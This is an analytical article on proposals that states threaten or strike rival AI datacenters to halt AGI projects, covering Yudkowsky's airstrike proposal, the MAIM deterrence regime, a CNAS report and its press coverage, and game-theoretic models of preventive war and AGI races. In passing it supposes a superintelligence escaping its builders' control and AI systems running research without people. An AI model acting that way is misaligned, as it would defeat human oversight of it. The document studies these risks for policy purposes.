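# Nuclear Deterrence and Threats to Strike Foreign AI Datacenters

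## The threats that have been proposed

Companies train and run the largest AI systems in datacenters, buildings that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Since 2023 a few AI researchers and security analysts have argued that if a rival state came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, another state could try to stop the project by threatening to wreck the datacenters. AGI means AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. These writers would consider the threat even against a rival with nuclear weapons. They mostly have the United States and China in mind, and to a lesser extent Russia.

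Two fears motivate the idea. Some people think nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so whoever builds one may kill everyone, including themselves. Others worry that the builder will be able to control it and will then dominate every other state. The difference matters because people who fear loss of control want every country to stop, including their own, while people who fear only domination may be content for their own country to continue.

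### Some terms from the Cold War

Most of the vocabulary comes from nuclear strategy. *Deterrence* means persuading a state not to start something by threatening to punish it or make the attempt fail. When the United States joined NATO in 1949, it promised to treat an attack on Western Europe as an attack on itself, and Moscow could comply by keeping its army where it was. *Compellence*, coined by the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1960s, means using threats to make a state stop or undo something, as when John F. Kennedy demanded in October 1962 that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. Complying with such a demand means retreating, often in public, whereas a deterred state can carry on as before and deny that it ever planned anything.

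Threats over AI are hard to place on either side of this distinction. The United States and China already have large AI industries, so a government that says "Do not build superintelligence" may mean it as deterrence, while the other government may hear an order to shut down an existing industry.

A threat can also work by *denial* or by *punishment*. Denial makes the project fail, as when a country mines its own harbours to show an invader that a landing would not work. Punishment imposes pain for pursuing the project and may leave the project alone, as economic sanctions do. Wrecking a datacenter is mostly denial, though losing a building worth billions of dollars is also punishment.

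*Credibility* is the target's belief that the other side would carry out its threat, so even a sincere threat can lack it. Charles de Gaulle doubted in 1961 that an American president would trade New York for Paris, and France went on building its own nuclear force.

A *preventive* strike tries to stop a danger that the striking state expects later. Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981, before Iraq had a bomb or the means to make one. A *pre-emptive* strike responds to an attack that the striking state believes is imminent. Israel described its raid on Egypt's airfields in June 1967 this way, though historians still argue about how imminent an Egyptian attack was. Writers on AI often use "preemptive" for both, but nearly every strike they discuss is preventive by these definitions, since it would come before the dangerous system exists. Confusing the two matters because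 pre-emption has many more defenders in law and diplomacy than prevention does.

A *second strike* is nuclear retaliation by a state that has been attacked with nuclear weapons. Britain keeps a missile submarine at sea at all times so that it could retaliate even if nothing at home survived. When two rivals both have this ability and enough warheads, each can destroy the other even after being attacked. This condition is called *mutual assured destruction*, or MAD. The United States and the Soviet Union had reached it by the late 1960s.

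### Three threats that sound alike

Arguments about "nuclear threats over AI" tend to run together three threats that differ in who would use a nuclear weapon first, and why.

| Threat | What the state that makes it announces | Who would go nuclear first |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional strike | It will destroy a rival's datacenter with ordinary weapons, and it accepts the risk that the rival answers with nuclear ones | The owner of the datacenter, if anyone |
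| Nuclear ultimatum | It will use nuclear weapons against a rival that builds AGI | The state that made the threat |
| Nuclear shield | It will use nuclear weapons against anyone who attacks its own datacenters | The owner of the datacenter |

If one government threatens to bomb another's datacenter with conventional weapons, the natural reply is to threaten nuclear retaliation, so both threats could easily be made in the same crisis. The first government would insist that it will strike regardless of the consequences, and each would hope that the other was bluffing.

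None of the three proposals below makes a nuclear ultimatum, though many people hear one when someone mentions airstrikes and nuclear war in the same paragraph. One proposal is vague enough about its most extreme measures that it does not clearly rule out such an ultimatum.

### Yudkowsky's airstrikes

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had worked on the dangers of AI for about twenty years, thought this was far too little. His TIME magazine article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) argued that if anyone builds a sufficiently powerful AI under anything like present conditions, everyone will die.

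He proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, with no exemption for governments or armies. States would track the chips and cap the computing power anyone may use in a single run. They would lower the cap over the years as better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing power.

Yudkowsky wrote that if a country refused to join the ban, its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban. He also wanted diplomats to say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary to reduce the danger from large training runs.

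Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes on countries that would not sign. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant that if a non-signatory is building a datacenter that might kill everyone, other states should be willing to destroy it, even if the non-signatory is a nuclear power that threatens to retaliate. Those states would be accepting the risk that the other country starts a nuclear exchange. He saw no reason to give up the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons, or to use a nuclear weapon on a datacenter when a conventional one would do. In the table's terms, he proposed the conventional strike and rejected the nuclear ultimatum.

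The distinction is real, and critics who ignore it are attacking a proposal that Yudkowsky never made. But it may not offer much comfort. A government that bombs a nuclear power's most valued datacenter leaves the decision about first use of nuclear weapons to a frightened and humiliated rival. People in the cities on either side may not care much who fired first. Yudkowsky acknowledges this risk but argues that it is worth taking because the alternative is certain death. His whole proposal depends on that premise.

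In his clarification, Yudkowsky also argues for announcing the threat. In his scenario, Britain, the United States and China all come to believe that large training runs could annihilate humanity, and Russia builds a large datacenter anyway. Russia commits itself to a nuclear reply to any conventional attack, believing that the allies will then back down, while the allies believe that they have to strike regardless. The result is a war caused by a misunderstanding that a plain statement might have cleared up. Yudkowsky points out that this holds even if the allies are wrong about AI, because their beliefs and intentions determine whether they strike, and Russia needs to know both well in advance.

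This seems right as an argument for openness, since a state that really will strike does better to say so early. But it is not a reason to strike, and it does not show that the target will listen. Yudkowsky says that both world wars began because it was unclear what would trigger force. This fits 1914 fairly well, since Berlin was unsure until very late whether Britain would fight. It fits 1939 less well, because Britain had clearly and publicly guaranteed Poland in March of that year, and Hitler invaded anyway, doubting that the British would act on the guarantee.

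Yudkowsky grants that the plan breaks with normal practice. Most treaties, including those against the spread of nuclear weapons, bind only the states that sign them, and an alliance that declares its intent to bomb outsiders would be extraordinary. He offers Osirak as a precedent. He also did not expect any government to adopt the plan. In his TIME article, he writes that policymakers would agree to so large a demand only if they realised that business as usual means the death of their own children. This is a demanding condition for the threat, because the governments making it would have to hold that belief and the target would have to see that they hold it.

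### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their argument relies on rival states' self-interest and doesn't require a treaty or a worldwide ban. A state racing toward superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger every other state, or keep control and dominate them. Its rivals therefore have a motive to sabotage the project before it finishes, and a state that foresees the sabotage has a motive not to begin. They call this regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

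The name deliberately echoes MAD, although under MAIM a state acts before it has suffered the loss it fears, which changes when the threat is worth carrying out. Two of the paper's three writers drew the parallel in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed published the same week as the paper. They write that America's monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted about four years, after which Soviet scientists caught up and the fear of retaliation kept both sides from striking first. This compresses the history. The first Soviet test did come after four years, in 1949, but the Soviet Union needed well over another decade before it could be sure of destroying the United States in reply. Any AI version of MAD might also have a long period in which the two sides are unevenly matched.

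What a state would actually do to a rival's project runs up a ladder of escalation:

1. Espionage, to find out how far the project has got.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run so that the finished system disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks that visibly disrupt the work.
4. Physical strikes on datacenters.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI.

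Everything from covert sabotage to physical strikes is deterrence by denial. Threats to other assets are deterrence by punishment, and the proposal is vague about these. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe states climbing the escalation ladders that already exist between them, which end in nuclear war when both states are nuclear powers. MAIM therefore sets no clear limit on escalation, though it contains no nuclear ultimatum.

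MAIM relies mainly on the threat of cyberattacks, which its three proposers think will probably make physical strikes unnecessary. The TIME op-ed describes a scenario in which China has overtaken the American laboratories and is close to a superintelligence that improves itself. The United States might then rationally threaten cyberattacks on China's datacenters, and the op-ed doesn't mention bombs. Bombing datacenters, which some summaries present as the whole plan, is the option MAIM's proposers like least. It remains part of the proposal because a state that has ruled out anything stronger than a cyberattack has nothing left to threaten if the cyberattack fails or the target withstands it.

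*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends ways to keep such a regime stable. It says rivals should explain the escalation ladder to each other, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They should build large datacenters far from cities, as the Cold War powers did with missile silos, so that an attack on one need not kill many civilians. They should also distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary uses of AI and leave the ordinary uses alone. Inspections could help them tell the two apart.

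MAIM is less even-handed in the op-ed than its name suggests. "Mutual" means that the United States cannot bid for superintelligence either, and the op-ed says that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would respond to an American bid much as Washington would respond to a Chinese one. Yet it also recommends that the United States expand its cyberattack capabilities, tighten export controls on chips and keep a competitive edge, and it describes MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage". A reader in Beijing could fairly ask whether the threats are meant to be balanced or to favor the United States. Mutual deterrence and the pursuit of advantage can coexist, as they did in the Cold War, when each side accepted MAD in some sense and kept looking for an edge.

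MAIM can also mean either a prediction or a recommendation. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI) from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, distinguishes the two. *Descriptive* MAIM is the prediction that the United States will not build superintelligence alone, because other states will threaten to sabotage it or will actually do so. *Normative* MAIM is the view that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to raise their capabilities slowly and together, each under the continued threat of sabotage, and that well-meaning people should try to bring this about. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang defend both, and IAPS notes that some of their critics have confused the two.

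The prediction and the advice need different evidence. Evidence about spying, hacking and governments' fears bears on the prediction. The advice depends on whether a world of standing sabotage threats is safer than the alternatives, which is much harder to know. Someone could accept the prediction and find the resulting world appalling, or could want a state to sabotage a nuclear power's flagship project but doubt that any would dare.

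### The CNAS report and its headlines

By the summer of 2026, the idea had reached a mainstream Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). On August 27, CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) by Jacob Stokes, deputy director of its Indo-Pacific Security Program and a national security staffer in the Obama administration. Press coverage of the report was badly wrong in places, so this section goes through who said what.

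Stokes assumes, without forecasting it, that AGI is imminent or already here, and works through four phases: both powers pursue it, one is close to having it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases may blur if nobody can observe when AGI emerges. He is also more skeptical than the MAIM writers about the benefits of having AGI. A state would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a lower cost than other ways of gaining them, and might sometimes fail. He also does not think that the goal of AGI guides China's AI community in the way it guides Silicon Valley.

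The CNAS summary lists nine recommendations. They include holding a scenario exercise on the point at which Washington might step in, and by what means, to keep China from reaching AGI, preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels with China on AI. The summary does not mention strikes, so someone who read only that far might think the newspaper reports about them were false.

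In report passages quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Stokes considers what a "laggard state" could do about a leader's AGI. It could sabotage the system by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and he thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. It could also bomb the datacenters with conventional munitions, which Stokes says would cross a major threshold in relations between the United States and China. According to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French account of the report, he calls bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

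Stokes made the remarks that reached the news at an online event a week after publication. 三立新聞網's *陸恐先實現「通用人工智慧」 前白宮官員：美應考慮軍事打擊或技術竊取* (2026), a story from a Taiwanese broadcaster, dates the event to September 3. According to the South China Morning Post, he said there that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. He compared this to an earlier generation of policymakers, who learned how nuclear weapons worked and based their policy on the science. Citing the written text, the newspaper also reported that he wants the government to consider strikes on the datacenters that train and run a Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before the AGI exists, and to weigh the risk of general war.

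Stokes wrote about military strikes as an option and asked officials to prepare for the decision, but he did not recommend a strike or draft a threat for Washington to issue. A threat needs a demand, a consequence and somebody with the authority to deliver it. A think tank's scenario exercise has none of these, though a government that ran the exercise would be better able to judge whether it had a threat worth making.

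Press accounts soon blurred the difference between studying a strike and urging one. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) kept the word "consider" from the Hong Kong paper's headline. Wilkins opened with the idea of bombing the datacenters "to smithereens" and joined a sentence from the online event to quotations from the report as if Stokes had written them together. By September 11 the headline had become an imperative, in Collins's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026). An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, then classified the report itself as a hazard. The entry is poor evidence of what Stokes wrote, but many more people will read summaries like it than will read the report.

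The most substantial criticism in the coverage came from William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington. He told the South China Morning Post that strikes would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers, and that striking datacenters because of how China might or might not use them later would be "the height of recklessness". Stokes had already conceded the first point. The second is an objection to prevention itself, and it is stronger because the same chips could train an AGI or serve a shopping site. Datacenters were already wartime targets, since Iran had bombed Amazon datacenters in the Gulf that March, but that happened during an existing conflict. Hartung's objection is weaker against a strike on an AGI that is demonstrably running, but by then a strike may be too late.

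Chinese outlets picked up the story within a day or so. 中华网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), from the military pages of a Chinese news portal, has a headline that calls the idea "utterly reckless" and says an American think tank has actually proposed it. The headline puts "utterly reckless" in quotation marks, and the phrase looks very much like a translation of Hartung. The item's description of the story is milder, saying that the think tank "openly discusses" strikes. In 看看新闻全球眼's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), a video item, Peng Jiahao of a Shanghai AI research institute attributes such talk to American anxiety. This item says Stokes wants agencies to assess what intelligence they would need to *carry out* a strike, while the Hong Kong paper wrote "justify". Both Chinese items describe the report as reeking of gunpowder, in the same words, so they probably share a source and should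 not count as independent readings. They are also media commentary, so they tell us little about how Chinese officials saw the report.

Stokes worries about a surprise Chinese breakthrough, perhaps through robotics, where China is strong. As of September 2026, though, Epoch AI estimated that the United States led China in frontier models by some months. IAPS likewise analyzes a case in which the United States is ahead and China carries out the sabotage. Americans who accept that a lagging state may bomb the leader's datacenters are therefore, for now, mainly granting that right to China.

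## When a state would gain by carrying out the threat

A state launches a nuclear second strike after it has suffered destruction, but it would have to strike a datacenter before the harm occurred, while its cities were intact and its leaders could still decide to wait another month.

If thousands of Soviet warheads had landed on the United States, firing back would have saved almost nobody, and a president who weighed the choice coolly might have seen no point in it. But the president would have had very little left to lose, and the missile crews had trained to launch, so Soviet planners could never count on restraint. A leader considering bombing a datacenter still has nearly everything to lose, so it is harder to show that the strike would be in that leader's interest.

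### Where the comparison with MAD breaks down

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that they think made MAD work and check whether MAIM has each one.

| What made MAD work | What a state faces with a rival's AI project |
|---|---|
| Launching missiles crosses an unmistakable line | Progress comes in small steps, and no single step obviously calls for a response |
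| The victim can see the attack coming | Developers might hide a project, and outsiders might misjudge one they can see |
| The victim knows who attacked | Advanced AI could disguise who is behind an attack |
| Enough weapons survive to hit back | Nobody knows what an AI-enabled attack could disable |
| Retaliation gets through and devastates the attacker | Sabotage may fail, and the owner can rebuild or train elsewhere |
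| The weapons do nothing until someone fires them | Developers could lose control of the AI |
| Both sides understand all of the above | Few governments think in these terms yet |

They judge that MAIM lacks the clear line, the visibility, the attribution and the shared understanding, and they leave the other features open.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this objection relies on standards meant for a different kind of deterrence. MAD depends on retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state acts first, which they compare to American efforts against Iran's nuclear program. (They call this preemption, though by the definitions above it is mostly prevention.) A state therefore doesn't need to survive an attack before it can disrupt a project. It can also stay anonymous, since a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hesitate whoever the saboteur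 is. They add that MAD has lasted even though reality often strained its assumptions, and that MAIM only needs to hold for some years, until states can build a verifiable regime.

They are right that surviving a first strike is irrelevant here, and mostly right about attribution, though an anonymous saboteur will have trouble making demands. But a state that acts first still has to notice the project, understand what it is and be able to stop it. A threat to act first is also harder to believe than a threat to retaliate, which was credible largely because the state making it would have so little left to protect. The comparison with Iran obscures this difference because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

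### The threatening state's calculation

Suppose a state is deciding whether to bomb a rival's AGI project. Its decision depends on six quantities:

- *q* is the chance that the project, left alone, inflicts a terrible loss on the state, through domination or loss of control.
- *L* is the size of that loss.
- *d* is the share of that chance that a strike would remove.
- *r* is the risk that the strike leads to nuclear war.
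- *N* is what the state would lose in a nuclear war.
- *C* covers the other costs, such as conventional fighting, broken trade and angry allies.

If the state holds back, its expected loss is q·L. If it strikes, some of the danger remains and new dangers appear, so its expected loss is (1 − d)·q·L + r·N + C. Striking is better when the second figure is smaller, which simplifies to:

d·q·L > r·N + C

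The left side is the harm that the strike prevents on average, and the right side is the harm that it causes.

Nobody has measured these quantities, so all the numbers in this section are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose a strike removes 30% of the danger (d = 0.3) and the project has an even chance of doing the harm (q = 0.5). Suppose also that the strike carries a 10% risk of nuclear war (r = 0.1), that nuclear war would be a loss of 100 to the state, and that the strike's other losses come to 2. The right side is then 12. If the feared loss is 40, the left side is 6 and the state should not strike. If the feared loss is 100, as bad as the nuclear war itself, the left side is 15 and the state would gain by striking.

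The break-even loss is 80, so with these numbers a state should strike only if it thinks the rival's AGI would be at least four-fifths as bad as a nuclear war. Even at a loss of 100, as bad as a nuclear war, striking is only slightly better than not striking. The decision reverses if the risk of nuclear war is 14% instead of 10%, or if the strike removes 20% of the danger instead of 30%.

Yudkowsky's position implies very high values of q and L. He thinks the project would almost certainly kill everyone, and that extinction is much worse than a nuclear war that leaves survivors. If q is 1 and L is 1,000, a strike that removes 30% of the danger prevents 300 units of harm, which would justify the strike even if it were certain to start a nuclear war. But the result still depends on d. If other countries keep building, bombing one datacenter might remove only 1% of the danger, and the strike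 would then prevent 10 units of harm but cause 12. This is one reason he wants a worldwide ban and not just a few air raids.

The inequality compares a strike with doing nothing, but governments usually have other options. Suppose a cyberattack would remove 20% of the danger, with a 1% risk of nuclear war and other losses of 1. If L is 100, the cyberattack prevents an expected loss of 10 and causes an expected loss of 2, for a net gain of 8, compared with 3 for bombing. The state would try hacking first, as MAIM's proposers expect, and would threaten to bomb mainly in case hacking failed.

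Attacks with little downside for the attacker are also hard to deter. The political scientist Karl Mueller points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that defences deter an attacker only if attacking has some downside. When it has almost none, even a tiny chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. Mueller sorts the ways of averting a preventive attack into three groups, and each changes different terms of the inequality. Protecting the project lowers d, threatening to retaliate raises r or C, and reassuring the rival, perhaps by sharing the technology, lowers q or L.

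The owner of the datacenter therefore has some control over whether a strike is worth it. Wildeford and Delaney make this their main objection to MAIM's credibility. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would risk nuclear retaliation even if it only hacked a datacenter. To deter a strike in the example with L at 100, the owner only has to convince the attacker that the risk of nuclear war is 14%.

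Mueller stresses that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence than its actual rate of progress. If the true loss would be 40 but a frightened government estimates it at 100, the government will launch a strike that leaves it worse off. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND analyst, argues that intelligence about a rival's AI would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. It also argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, which, if true, would keep d low.

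### The target's calculation

A state that makes a threat would much prefer not to carry it out. Whether it must do so depends on a second calculation, made by the state that owns the project. Let *V* be the value to that state of finishing the project, *s* the probability it assigns to a strike if it continues, *K* any punishment beyond the damage to the project, and *X* the harm it fears if it stops. For simplicity, let *d* be both the share of the danger that a strike removes and the share of the project's value that it destroys.

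If the target carries on, it expects V − s·(d·V + K). If it stops, it gets −X. So it stops only if:

s·(d·V + K) > V + X

For example, a project might be worth 50, with d at 0.3 as before, a punishment of 20 and nothing to fear from stopping. If struck, the target would lose 15 in project value and 20 in punishment, 35 in total. It would lose 50 by stopping, so it carries on even if it is certain that the strike will happen.

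With a punishment of 100, the threatened state would lose 115 if struck, and it stops if it thinks the chance of a strike is above about 0.43. If it also expects to lose 30 by stopping, perhaps because its rival will then race ahead and bully it, it stops only if it thinks the chance is above about 0.70.

The condition is hardest to meet when K is zero. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses about as much by halting a program as by having it sabotaged. The algebra supports their objection. Since s and d are at most 1, s·d·V can never exceed V, and a threat that only damages the project gives the target no reason to stop. Ordinary military denial works better because a failed attack brings further losses. An army that attacks a defended coast loses soldiers as well as the battle, while a government whose datacenter is destroyed has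 mostly lost something it would have had to give up anyway. The government has also wasted the money it spent, which belongs in K, but that loss would be enough to stop only projects that were barely worth starting.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. They would aim the threats at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people, and they expect a threatened state to turn to slower and less dangerous methods. That state would also have to spend money on protection, and others would learn about its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. They doubt that any state would continue despite the threats.

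Their point about dangerous methods is strong. If a demand covers only one method, V shrinks to the extra value of using that method. If that value is 10 instead of 50, then with the original punishment of 20, the target stops if it puts the chance of a strike above about 0.43. Reaching that threshold previously required a punishment of 100. Narrowing the demand can therefore have the same effect as a fivefold increase in punishment, provided that the methods it still allows are much safer.

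Harsher punishment is also worse for the threatening state, because it makes nuclear war more likely. Suppose that raising K to 100 also raises r from 0.1 to 0.2. The strike would then cause harm of 22 and prevent harm of 15, so the state would be foolish to carry it out. A target that can work this out will lower its estimate of s.

Striking becomes worthwhile again if the threatening state fears the project enough. If L is 200, the strike prevents a loss of 30. But if the state fears the project because the winner will dominate everyone else, the project is probably worth a great deal to the winner too. If V is also 200, the target would lose 160 from a strike that was certain to come, which is less than the 200 it hopes to gain. The target therefore continues the project, and the threatening state strikes.

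If the target shares its rival's fear that its AGI would escape control, V is low or even negative, and the target needs little persuading. It is harder to persuade if it thinks it can control its AGI but its rival thinks nobody can.

### Why the two states might not find a deal

Two states heading for that kind of war would both be better off with a compromise. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives two reasons they might not reach one. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to lie about it. A state may also be unable to commit itself to keeping a bargain once circumstances change. Fearon argues that this *commitment problem* causes preventive war.

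In his model, a rising state A and a declining state B divide something worth 1 in every period. A makes a demand, and B either accepts it or fights. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. A would win a war today with probability p₁ and a later war with a higher probability p₂. War costs B an amount c, and both states value each period at a fraction δ of the one before. Even if A gives up everything in the first period, B will attack at once if:

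δ·p₂ − p₁ > c·(1 − δ)²

Suppose δ is 0.9, which makes the whole future worth 10. A's chance of winning a war is 0.5 now and will be 0.9 next period, and fighting lowers B's payoff by 1. If B fights now, it expects half of 10, minus 1, which is 4. If it accepts peace, it gets at most 1 today and nothing afterward. A can safely demand everything next period because B would then expect only one-tenth of 10, minus 1, from a war, which is 0. B therefore attacks now, because it expects 4 from war and at most 1 from peace.

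B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, even though it has no reason to expect an attack from A. Neither side has misjudged the other. A might sincerely promise to be moderate, but nobody could hold it to that promise later.

Fearon illustrates this with 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia could not credibly promise to show restraint toward Austria in the Balkans once it was stronger, so there was little point in offering such a promise. Fearon thinks this problem made Germany more willing to risk war but was not the only cause.

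*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that other states might happily accept a rival's superintelligence if it came with a reliable promise to share the wealth and leave them alone. But the post also argues that a state which builds superintelligence alone is more likely than not to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, and no outside power could then make it keep the promise.

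The same difficulty affects smaller compromises. Powell (2006) showed that one mechanism underlies preventive war, surprise attack and disputes over things that change future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia at the time of Munich. If a government lets its rival train a somewhat larger model in exchange for trade concessions, the model may give the rival more bargaining power in the next negotiation.

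Fearon's model also includes ways to prevent war. The rising state, A, may have a reason to limit its own growth, because if its chance of winning rises only to 0.55 in the example, B can expect up to 4.15 from peace, slightly more than the 4 from fighting. B would also have no need to attack now if it could commit to fighting later, when A makes excessive demands. A believable threat to act later can thus prevent a war today, which is the best theoretical argument for something like MAIM. Greater losses from war would also discourage B from attacking. If those losses exceed 4, B does better to accept peace and submit later, and a nuclear war would surely be that damaging.

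Fearon does not think AGI fits his model very well. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues' collection, he argues that a nuclear-armed state that loses the race will still be able to destroy its rival's cities, so its power will not fall far enough to justify a preventive attack. The next section discusses that claim. In the same collection, Mueller notes that China might not want to strike even if it were behind, because it might expect to copy American AI and put it to better use.

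The stronger state can also have a motive to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider wars to secure AGI's advantages as well as wars to deny them to a rival. A state that already has AGI might attack to remain the only state that has it.

### The "Suicide Region"

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025), Tan argues, more pessimistically, that AGI races lack the threat of a second strike that stabilizes nuclear standoffs, and that rational states will therefore race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off.

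Two identical states each choose whether to deploy an AGI or wait. Deploying costs *I*. The AGI is safe with probability π, in which case it is worth V to the state that deployed it. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. In the simplest version the winner takes everything, and the payoffs are:

- Deploy first: π·V − (1 − π)·D − I
- Wait while the rival deploys: −(1 − π)·D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. The state deploys whenever π·V exceeds I, however large D is. A state with no rival would have to count the catastrophe, and would deploy only if π·V exceeded I + (1 − π)·D. Tan calls the gap between these two thresholds the *suicide region*, because states there deploy an AGI that they expect to leave them worse off than if nobody had built one.

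For example, suppose π is 0.5, D is 200 and I is 10. A state in the race deploys if the AGI is worth more than 20, while a state on its own deploys only if it is worth more than 220. If the AGI is worth 100, a state in the race deploys because its expected loss is 60 if it deploys and 100 if it waits. If D doubles to 400, the upper threshold rises to 420, which widens the suicide region, but the lower threshold stays at 20, so a state in the race is no more likely to wait.

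(The paper prints a condition for the region to exist that includes V, which must be a slip, since neither threshold depends on it. When the winner takes everything, the region exists for any D above zero.)

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits survives with a payoff of roughly zero. Only a state that attacks and fails to disarm its enemy brings on D, so D no longer cancels out when comparing attacking with waiting, and a deadlier war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, he says, a leader that succeeds faces no retaliation because it dominates everyone, and one that fails brings catastrophe on its rival as well as itself.

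The cancellation is correct given the payoffs. But the model cannot show that threats are useless in an AGI race, because its players cannot make them. Suppose that if a state moved to deploy, a rival would strike it with probability 0.5 and inflict a punishment of 100. Ignoring any damage to the AGI itself, deploying would then lose 110 on average and waiting would still lose 100, so the state would wait. This penalty doesn't cancel because only a state that deploys suffers it.

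One of Tan's remedies works the same way. He proposes that developers post a deposit, which they forfeit if they deploy an AGI without a safety certificate, and calculates that a deposit of twice D would close the suicide region. He admits that nobody could post that much, although a smaller deposit would still help. A military threat needs no deposit, but the rival has to believe it.

States might also prefer an actual strike to either of Tan's choices, waiting or racing. On the earlier figures, a state loses 12 by striking and removes 30% of the danger from the rival's AGI. Its total expected loss is 82, including 70 from the remaining danger, compared with 100 if it waits and 60 if it races. A strike would have to remove more than 52% of the danger to beat racing. This crude comparison ignores anything the state might gain later by deploying its own AGI, but it suggests that strikes are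 more tempting to a state too far behind to race than to one nearly level with its rival.

Tan's results depend most on the assumption that the rival will deploy whatever happens. If the rival would hold back too, waiting is worth zero and the catastrophe affects the decision again. Tan compares his results with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two states can both choose restraint, and restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. He says their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. But a threat of this kind is meant to make a rival that is already racing stop, and Tan assumes that the rival won't.

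Tan allows that the leader could safely take its time if reliable monitoring showed that its rival was years away from AGI. But he expects both to race once they are close, unless they have agreed to share the benefits.

His assumption that the loser gets nothing has a limited effect on the result. If the loser got a quarter of the prize, the lower threshold in the example would rise from 20 to 40. The region would disappear only if the loser's share reached about 48%. Fearon's objection is more serious, because a loser that kept its nuclear weapons would still have its second strike and could threaten a leader that tried to dominate it. Those weapons would not, however, protect it from an AGI that nobody controlled.

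Tan also considers a state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose it gives its own AGI a 50% chance of being safe and the rival's 40%. With D at 200, deploying first reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 20, more than the investment of 10, so it would deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing. But a state that distrusts its rival this much would have a strong reason to attack the rival's datacenters instead.

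For the same reason, a limited AI disaster might affect strikes and races differently. Tan predicts that such a "warning shot" would not slow the race, because D cancels out, and that it might speed up the states that trust themselves most. Nothing cancels in the threatening state's inequality, so a disaster that persuaded its government to raise its estimate of q or L would make it more willing to strike.

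### Root's games

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives the United States and China the option of sabotage, which Tan leaves out. Root starts with a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. This is roughly what MAIM's proposers predict, except that the states in Root's game carry out the sabotage, while under a successful MAIM regime they would mostly threaten it.

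Root then adds repeated rounds, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Players who meet repeatedly can often sustain cooperation by punishing cheats, but Fearon's 1995 paper gives a reason why this may fail. It describes two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can rely on punishing a betrayal later, because he may not survive it.

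A safe second strike removes that problem, because the player who is shot can still shoot back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, another forum post, describes MAD as a *stag hunt*, a game in which both players prefer to cooperate and will do so if each is confident the other will. Whether an AI race has the same structure depends on whether the loser could still hurt the winner.

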